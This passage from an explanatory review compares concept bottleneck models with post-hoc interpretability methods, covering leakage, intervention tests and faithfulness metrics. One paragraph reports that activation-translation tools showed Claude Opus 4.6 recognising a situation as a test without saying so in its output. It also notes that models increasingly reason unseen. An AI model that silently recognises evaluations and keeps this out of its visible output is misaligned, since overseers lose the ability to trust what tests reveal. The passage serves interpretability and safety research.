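L_leak = [(I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y)]²

The penalty is zero when the predicted score contains exactly as much information about the answer as the label does. In one model, the score for "athletic performance" at first differed between food, music and technology articles, although athletics should be equally irrelevant to all three. As the penalty took effect during training, the scores for the three topics became nearly the same.

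The model also replaces the linear answer predictor with one that learns a curve for each pair of a concept and a class. It can learn, for example, that raising the "athletic performance" score stops mattering once the score is high enough. The researchers expected this to reduce leakage, because the concept scores no longer have to make up for an answer predictor that is too simple.

These are the task accuracies with the smaller of two CLIP models:

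| Dataset | No bottleneck | Independent training | f-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| News with photographs | 98.5% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| CUB, 15 species | 91.3% | 66.2% | 79.3% |
| AG News (text only) | 90.6% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| DBpedia (text only) | 100.0% | 97.3% | 99.2% |

On the news photographs, measured leakage about the answer was 0.005, compared with 0.027 for independent training and more than 0.37 for the two other bottlenecks tested. Accuracy on CUB fell considerably, even though a program had written the birds' descriptions from their concept labels, so the text largely stated the concepts.

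Moreau and colleagues also replaced predicted scores with the reference values, starting with the most useful concepts. As they did so, only f-CBM became steadily more accurate. The independently trained model improved at first and then levelled off, and one of the other models got worse. But the reference values for the news data were similarity scores from other models, not human judgments. If those scores already reflect the article's section, the penalty allows f-CBM's scores to reflect it too.

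### Choosing first and naming afterwards

Another approach is to let a network find the concepts and ask people about only a few of them. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, start with a sparse autoencoder's unnamed features and an ordinary classifier, the teacher, trained on the same language model's activations. They then build a bottleneck one feature at a time:

1. Find the texts on which the bottleneck's output differs most from the teacher's.
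2. In those texts, find the tokens that matter to the teacher but not to the bottleneck.
3. Among the features active on those tokens, add the one that best accounts for the remaining difference, and retrain the bottleneck.

The process stops when the bottleneck is about as accurate as the teacher or no longer improves. The features are named only after this. A final round of training lets the bottleneck answer from the first few features alone, so it needs fewer features for easy inputs.

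On AG News, about 94 features gave 90.4% accuracy, the same as a linear classifier using 31,477 features. On PubMed-20k, where the task is to identify the role of each sentence in a medical abstract, 100 features reached 76.0%, compared with 73.6% for 25,893 features. Using 94 features instead of 31,477 makes it feasible for a person to check every feature's name.

The selected features were also easier to describe. One language model described each feature from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict how strongly new texts would activate the feature. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.47 on AG News and 0.53 on PubMed-20k, compared with 0.33 and 0.45 for the full sets of features. Even for the selected features, the descriptions account for only about a quarter of the variation in activation, so Stammer and colleagues are right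 to recommend that a person check the names.

They also point out that the bottleneck will copy any shortcut the teacher uses and can't include a concept the autoencoder never learned. If the pool has no feature for sarcasm, for example, the method won't find one. It still needs class labels to train the teacher.

### Translating activations into text

All these methods end with a list of concepts, which people write in advance or select later. An alternative is to translate a model's activations directly into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model to do this. One turns an activation vector into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate rebuilding and needs no concept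 labels.

Anthropic used this method to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Some descriptions indicated that the model had recognised a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. A fixed list of concepts would have revealed this only if someone had thought to include "being tested".

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explains why Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from a complete account of how networks function to work that could help with AI safety within about 18 months. Models now do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so reading their output may reveal fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations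 directly.

One reason to be cautious about translated activations is that training rewards accurate rebuilding of the activation vector, whether or not the description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in the training explicitly encourages the descriptions to be faithful or even understandable. They found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main findings with other methods. Still, a description could contain a false detail that helps the second model rebuild the vector.

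Simpler tools have reliability problems too. The Jacobian lens uses a linear calculation to read words from a model's intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some token positions corrupts its results. Their improved version discards much of this noise and filters out spurious words.

Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trains a language model to write texts that strongly activate a direction, rather than to describe the direction. These texts are easier to check than descriptions, because anyone can run the original model on them and measure the activation. The generated texts activated 89% of the autoencoder features set aside for testing, and they revealed the concepts behind steering vectors about as well as the descriptions did. But someone still has to decide what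 the texts have in common. If they are all sarcastic remarks about late trains, the direction could stand for sarcasm, trains or delays, and finding out which requires texts that have one without the others.

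## Which route gives the more faithful explanation?

If a hospital wants to know why its x-ray network missed a fracture last month, only post-hoc analysis of that network could help. A concept bottleneck trained today didn't make that decision, so even faithful explanations of its own output wouldn't explain the miss. A hospital that is still choosing a network can compare the two routes directly.

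The result of such a comparison can depend on the test. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test, sufficiency, keeps only the features that an explanation cites and checks that the network's score stays high. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those features and checks that the score falls. Suppose that a network's score for "parrot" depends as follows on which parts of the bird are visible:

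| Visible parts | Score |
|---|---|
| Beak, wing and tail | 0.90 |
| Beak only | 0.60 |
| Wing only | 0.30 |
| Wing and tail | 0.85 |
| Beak and tail | 0.65 |

One explanation is based on the beak and another on the wing. The beak explanation does better on sufficiency, because keeping only the beak lowers the score by 0.30, while keeping only the wing lowers it by 0.60. The wing explanation does better on comprehensiveness, because removing the wing lowers the score by 0.25, while removing the beak lowers it by 0.05.

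Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice must be justified by how people will use the explanation. They analyse explanations that cite input features, but tests of concepts involve the same kind of choice. A radiologist who wants to correct a model needs it to respond to corrections, while an auditor who suspects a shortcut needs to know which part of the picture a score depends on.

### Rudin's argument

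Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for models that are interpretable by design. The argument has four main premises:

1. Interpretable models need not be less accurate.
2. No explanation of a black box is completely faithful to it.
3. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much to be useful.
4. Black boxes are hard to check and hard to combine with information they don't use.

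Rudin concludes that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and suggests a rule against deploying a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from tabular data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the researchers gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. In records from Florida, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors. Rudin argues that limited data usually allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that a large enough set of them probably includes a simple one. This is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the simple model. Tabular data also suit interpretable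 models because inputs such as age are already human concepts. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images and that interpretability is much harder to define there. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, concept bottleneck models did slightly better than a standard network on knee X-rays and worse on bird photographs.

Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a black box completely would be equal to it, so nobody would need the black box. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and users can't tell when. Even an explanation that matched every prediction might not be faithful, because it could use different features from the model. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the American data, so a second model could use race to reproduce the predictions of a model that never uses it.

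This is a strong objection to any method that fits a second model to the original network's answers. A similar worry applies to post-hoc bottlenecks, which replace the part of the network that produces the answer. The objection is weaker against methods that measure one property of the original network. For example, Pahde and colleagues' finding that a skin network relied on a timestamp is incomplete, because it describes only a small part of what the network does, but it is still true of that network.

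Rudin illustrates how an explanation can leave out too much with two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog. The heatmap for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". Post-hoc concepts at least partly answer this objection, since they are meant to show what in the image the network responds to, while a heatmap shows only where.

Two examples illustrate the premise about checking. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 factors has a 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ = 73% chance of containing at least one error. COMPAS also doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A concept bottleneck is easier to check, because a doctor can see which findings it uses and correct them.

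However, a concept bottleneck is only partly the kind of model Rudin recommends. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FaCT* that the network extracting its features remains uninterpretable. In Koh and colleagues' bird model, the readable part has 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights between concepts and species, while the network that predicts the concepts has more than 20 million. If a birder asks why the model chose a species, "hooked beak" may be a faithful answer. But if the birder then asks why the model gave "hooked beak" a high score, that is as hard to explain as any other network's output. The birder can check the score by looking at the bird, but that doesn't reveal what the score depends on.

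### Reading concepts from the two kinds of network

Koh and colleagues compared how accurately each route recovers the concepts. For the post-hoc route, they trained linear probes on the layers of a standard network and used the best probe.

| Model | Concept error, birds | Concept error, knees |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.034 | 0.529 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.034 | 0.527 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.031 | 0.543 |
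| Standard network with a probe | 0.093 | 0.680 |

The bird figures are the share of wrong labels, so the probe got about ten of the 112 concepts wrong per photograph and the bottlenecks about four. The knee figures are root mean square errors. The bottlenecks also did better on birds by F1 score, which doesn't reward correct answers of "absent", with 0.92 against the probe's 0.77. Probes did no better on a self-explaining network, which is meant to learn interpretable features without concept labels, and their concept error on the knees was 0.676.

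These results show that training on concept labels makes concepts easier to read from a network, as intended, but not which network's decisions depend on those concepts. If a probe can't find bone spurs in a standard network, the network may not represent them, in which case a faithful explanation would leave them out.

A model can also have low concept error if it takes the shortcut of recognising the species first and looking up its concepts, so that the concepts depend on the predicted species instead of the reverse. The standard network classified 82.5% of the test birds correctly, and concepts looked up from its answers would all be correct for those birds. If the species it confuses differ in a fifth of their concepts, the overall concept error would be 0.175 × 0.2 = 0.035, about the same as a bottleneck's.

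Koh and colleagues write that high concept accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for accurate post-hoc interpretation. They add that even when a probe predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to change the network's activations so that only this concept changes.

### Making a finished network respond

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a way to make such changes. Their method needs a small set of examples with concept labels and has three steps:

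1. Train a probe q to predict the concepts from a layer's activations z.
2. When a user supplies concept values c′, look for new activations z′ that are close to z but give the probe those values.
3. Run the rest of the network on z′ to get a new answer.

The second step minimises

λ · L_C(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

where L_C is the probe's error on the requested values, d is the distance between the old and new activations, and a larger λ puts more weight on the user's correction. With a linear probe, a single concept and ordinary distance, the shortest change is a step along the concept activation vector. Unlike TCAV, which considers only a tiny step in this direction, Laguna and colleagues take a full step and check whether the answer improves.

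They define intervenability as the average loss before the correction minus the average loss after it. In the earlier hooked-beak example, correcting one score raised the probability of the right species from 0.40 to 0.88. The loss, −log p, falls from 0.92 to 0.13, so this photograph contributes a difference of 0.79 to the average. The same measure applies to a bottleneck, so it is one of the few tests that can compare both routes on the same scale.

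Laguna and colleagues also used it for training. They kept the lower layers and the probe fixed and adjusted the upper layers so that the answer was right after a correction. Their most realistic test used chest x-rays with 14 labels from radiologists' reports. "No finding" was the answer to predict and the other 13 labels were the concepts. AUROC is the chance that an x-ray with a given label scores higher than one without it:

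| Model | Concepts, AUROC | Answer before corrections, AUROC | Do corrections help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished network with a probe | 0.743 | 0.789 | No |
| The same network after fine-tuning | 0.744 | 0.808 | Yes, the most |
| Concept bottleneck, joint training | 0.744 | 0.765 | Yes, but less |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 0.707 | 0.801 | Slightly, not at all, or they do harm |

By this measure, the concepts were equally easy to read from the first three models, but the models responded very differently to corrections. On a measure that focuses on the rarer "present" labels, the bottleneck scored higher than the finished network (0.224 against 0.170). Comparing the first two rows is especially informative because fine-tuning did not change the activations that the probe reads.

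The finished network's lack of response is surprising, since "no finding" should largely follow from the absence of the other findings. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the network may not rely strongly on these concepts. Or it may use them, but the probe's direction may be wrong, as with the crest and the brightness of the photograph. On photographs of animals, finished networks did respond to corrections, and a non-linear probe made the corrections more effective.

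The better route also depended on how complete the concepts were. On artificial data where the concepts determined the answer, corrections helped a bottleneck far more than a finished network, and fine-tuning nearly closed the gap. When the researchers left out relevant concepts, the finished network was more accurate than the bottleneck, and it remained so after fine-tuning.

But fine-tuning changes the network, so its new response is little evidence about decisions it made before. A network that has learned to respond to edited activations may also rely on other information when nobody edits them.

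### Removing parts of a bird

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) compared 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, including both post-hoc methods and networks with built-in explanations. It introduced the computer-drawn birds that Pahde and colleagues later adapted. The original version has 50 species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. A program can redraw any bird without one of these parts. The training images include such incomplete birds, so a bird without a beak isn't a new kind of input for the network.

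To test correctness, they removed each part in turn and measured how much the score for the species fell. They then compared the order of these drops with the order of importance in the explanation:

correctness = 1/2 + (1/2N) Σ ρₙ

Here N is the number of pictures and ρₙ is the rank correlation for picture n, which is 1 if the two orders agree and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. An explanation whose only error is to swap the two most important of five parts has a correlation of 0.9 and a correctness of 0.95. An explanation unrelated to the drops would have an average correctness of 0.5.

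BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches of the picture, had the best average over correctness and two other qualities. A post-hoc method for vision transformers came second. B-cos, a network whose layers allow an exact breakdown of each answer, did better than the other methods on the same underlying architecture. ProtoPNet, the prototype network that is Rudin's example for images, scored poorly on correctness. Of 1,000 patches that it matched with a prototype, only 510 touched the same part of the bird as the prototype, and 26.3% of the matched patches touched no part. Rudin is right that these matches are "the actual computations of the model", but a user who reads them as "this beak looks like that beak" will often be mistaken.

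So the route alone doesn't explain the ranking. BagNet and B-cos restrict how the whole network computes its answer, whereas ProtoPNet adds an interpretable layer to the end of an ordinary network, as a concept bottleneck does. That may be why ProtoPNet did worse, but these are only three designs.

Every method that Hesse and colleagues tested was weak on correctness. In 2026, *ConEx* scored 0.64 for correctness on the same birds, the best of the six post-hoc methods it compared, but this corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.28. The measure also treats each part separately, which is unfair to an explanation of a network that combines parts, like the one in the parrot example. More importantly for the choice of route, neither study tested a concept bottleneck.

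Each route has had its own location tests on real birds. Aysel and colleagues mapped where the concept scores of post-hoc bottlenecks came from. Even when an important concept was in the picture, its map often covered the whole bird or marked the wrong part. Bottlenecks trained with concept labels had similar problems in the tests that the CUB audit reviews. The tests differ, so we can't tell from them which route is worse.

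### Swapping concepts in a finished network

*Why Fake?* (2026) reports a much stronger response from finished networks that detect faked images. The method splits a layer's activations into a base and a set of concept values. The researchers took pairs of examples, combined the base of one with the concept values of the other, and ran the rest of the detector on the result. In 87.34% of cases, the output matched the detector's output for the example that supplied the concept values. Changing concept values also corrected 99.8% of misclassified examples.

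This is good evidence that the values influence the answer, but weaker evidence that each concept has the influence its name suggests, because the first test swaps all the values at once. If a detector only distinguishes real from fake and the pairs are random, a swap with no effect would also match about half the time. A large enough change in almost any useful direction can reverse an answer, so the 99.8% for the corrections would be more informative alongside the result for changes of the same size in random directions.

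### Designs that combine the routes

FaCT, the model that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues propose, finds its concepts without labels, as post-hoc methods often do, but uses them to compute the answer, as a bottleneck does. It starts from a trained B-cos network. A B-cos unit has a weight vector w of length 1 and no offset, and its output for an input x is

(w·x) · |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

where B is a fixed number that sets how strongly the unit favours inputs that point in the same direction as w. For any particular input, the cosine is just a number, so the unit multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A stack of such layers does the same, although the weights differ from picture to picture.

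FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder into this network and passes only the rebuilt activations on to the later layers. The score for a class is then an exact sum:

class score = Σₖ contribution of concept k

The concept values break down into contributions from pixels in the same way. This addresses the complaint about the opaque part of a bottleneck, at least for individual pictures. In one example, a concept for yellow in an early layer contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus". In another, the network misclassifies basketball as volleyball, and the breakdown shows that balls, jerseys and bare limbs contribute to both scores. In ImageNet tests, FaCT's accuracy was less than three percentage points below that of the B-cos networks it started from.

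Even when the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the output, removing a concept can change the output by a different amount than it contributed. For example, consider one unit with B = 2, w = (0.6, 0.8) and concept values of 3 and 4. The cosine is 1, so the output is 5, with 1.8 from the first concept and 3.2 from the second. Setting the second value to 0 lowers the cosine to 0.6 and the output to 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08, a drop of 3.92 rather than 3.2.

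Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also ran a deletion test, removing concepts in order of contribution. Class scores and accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by other measures of importance. So the contributions are a good guide to which concepts matter, even if they don't equal the effect of removing them.

Naming the concepts is a separate problem. The researchers used CLIP-Dissect to name six concepts from the basketball example, and it labeled the concept for limbs "flexible". So FaCT can show precisely how much a concept contributed while people remain unsure what the concept is.

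Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built named concepts into Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Their software reduced hundreds of millions of tags to about 33,000 concepts and labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with them. A concept module just before the final layer, containing 4% of the model's parameters, makes each token's score an exact sum of contributions from the named concepts and from unnamed parts that cover whatever the concepts miss. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with roughly two to 16 times as much computing power.

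The researchers also trained smaller models across a thousandfold range of computing power. The performance penalty from adding concepts did not grow with scale, and larger models passed more of their predictions through the concepts. This supports Rudin's first premise well beyond tabular data. But the concept labels are surrogates, and even if the parts add up exactly to the prediction, the part named "sarcasm" may not respond to sarcasm.

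### The routes side by side

A concept bottleneck has a clear advantage on one of the four tests below, whether the answer depends on the scores. This advantage is built into its design, but a side channel weakens it. Neither route has a good record on grounding.

| Test | Post-hoc analysis of a finished network | Concept bottleneck trained with labels | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | Worse on birds and knees (Koh and colleagues), about equal on chest x-rays by AUROC (Laguna and colleagues) | Better or about equal | A comparison on birds using labels for each photograph |
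| Grounding | Often poor in post-hoc bottlenecks (Aysel and colleagues) | Often poor, especially with class-level labels (the CUB audit) | One test of both routes on the same pictures, such as FunnyBirds |
| Dependence of the answer on the scores | Not guaranteed, and a probe alone can't show it | Guaranteed without a side channel, but the scores may contain leaked information | How much a side channel decides in individual cases |
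| Response to intervention | None on chest x-rays, some on animals, strong after fine-tuning (Laguna and colleagues) | Usually good, but leakage can make corrections harmful | Comparisons in which experts make the corrections |
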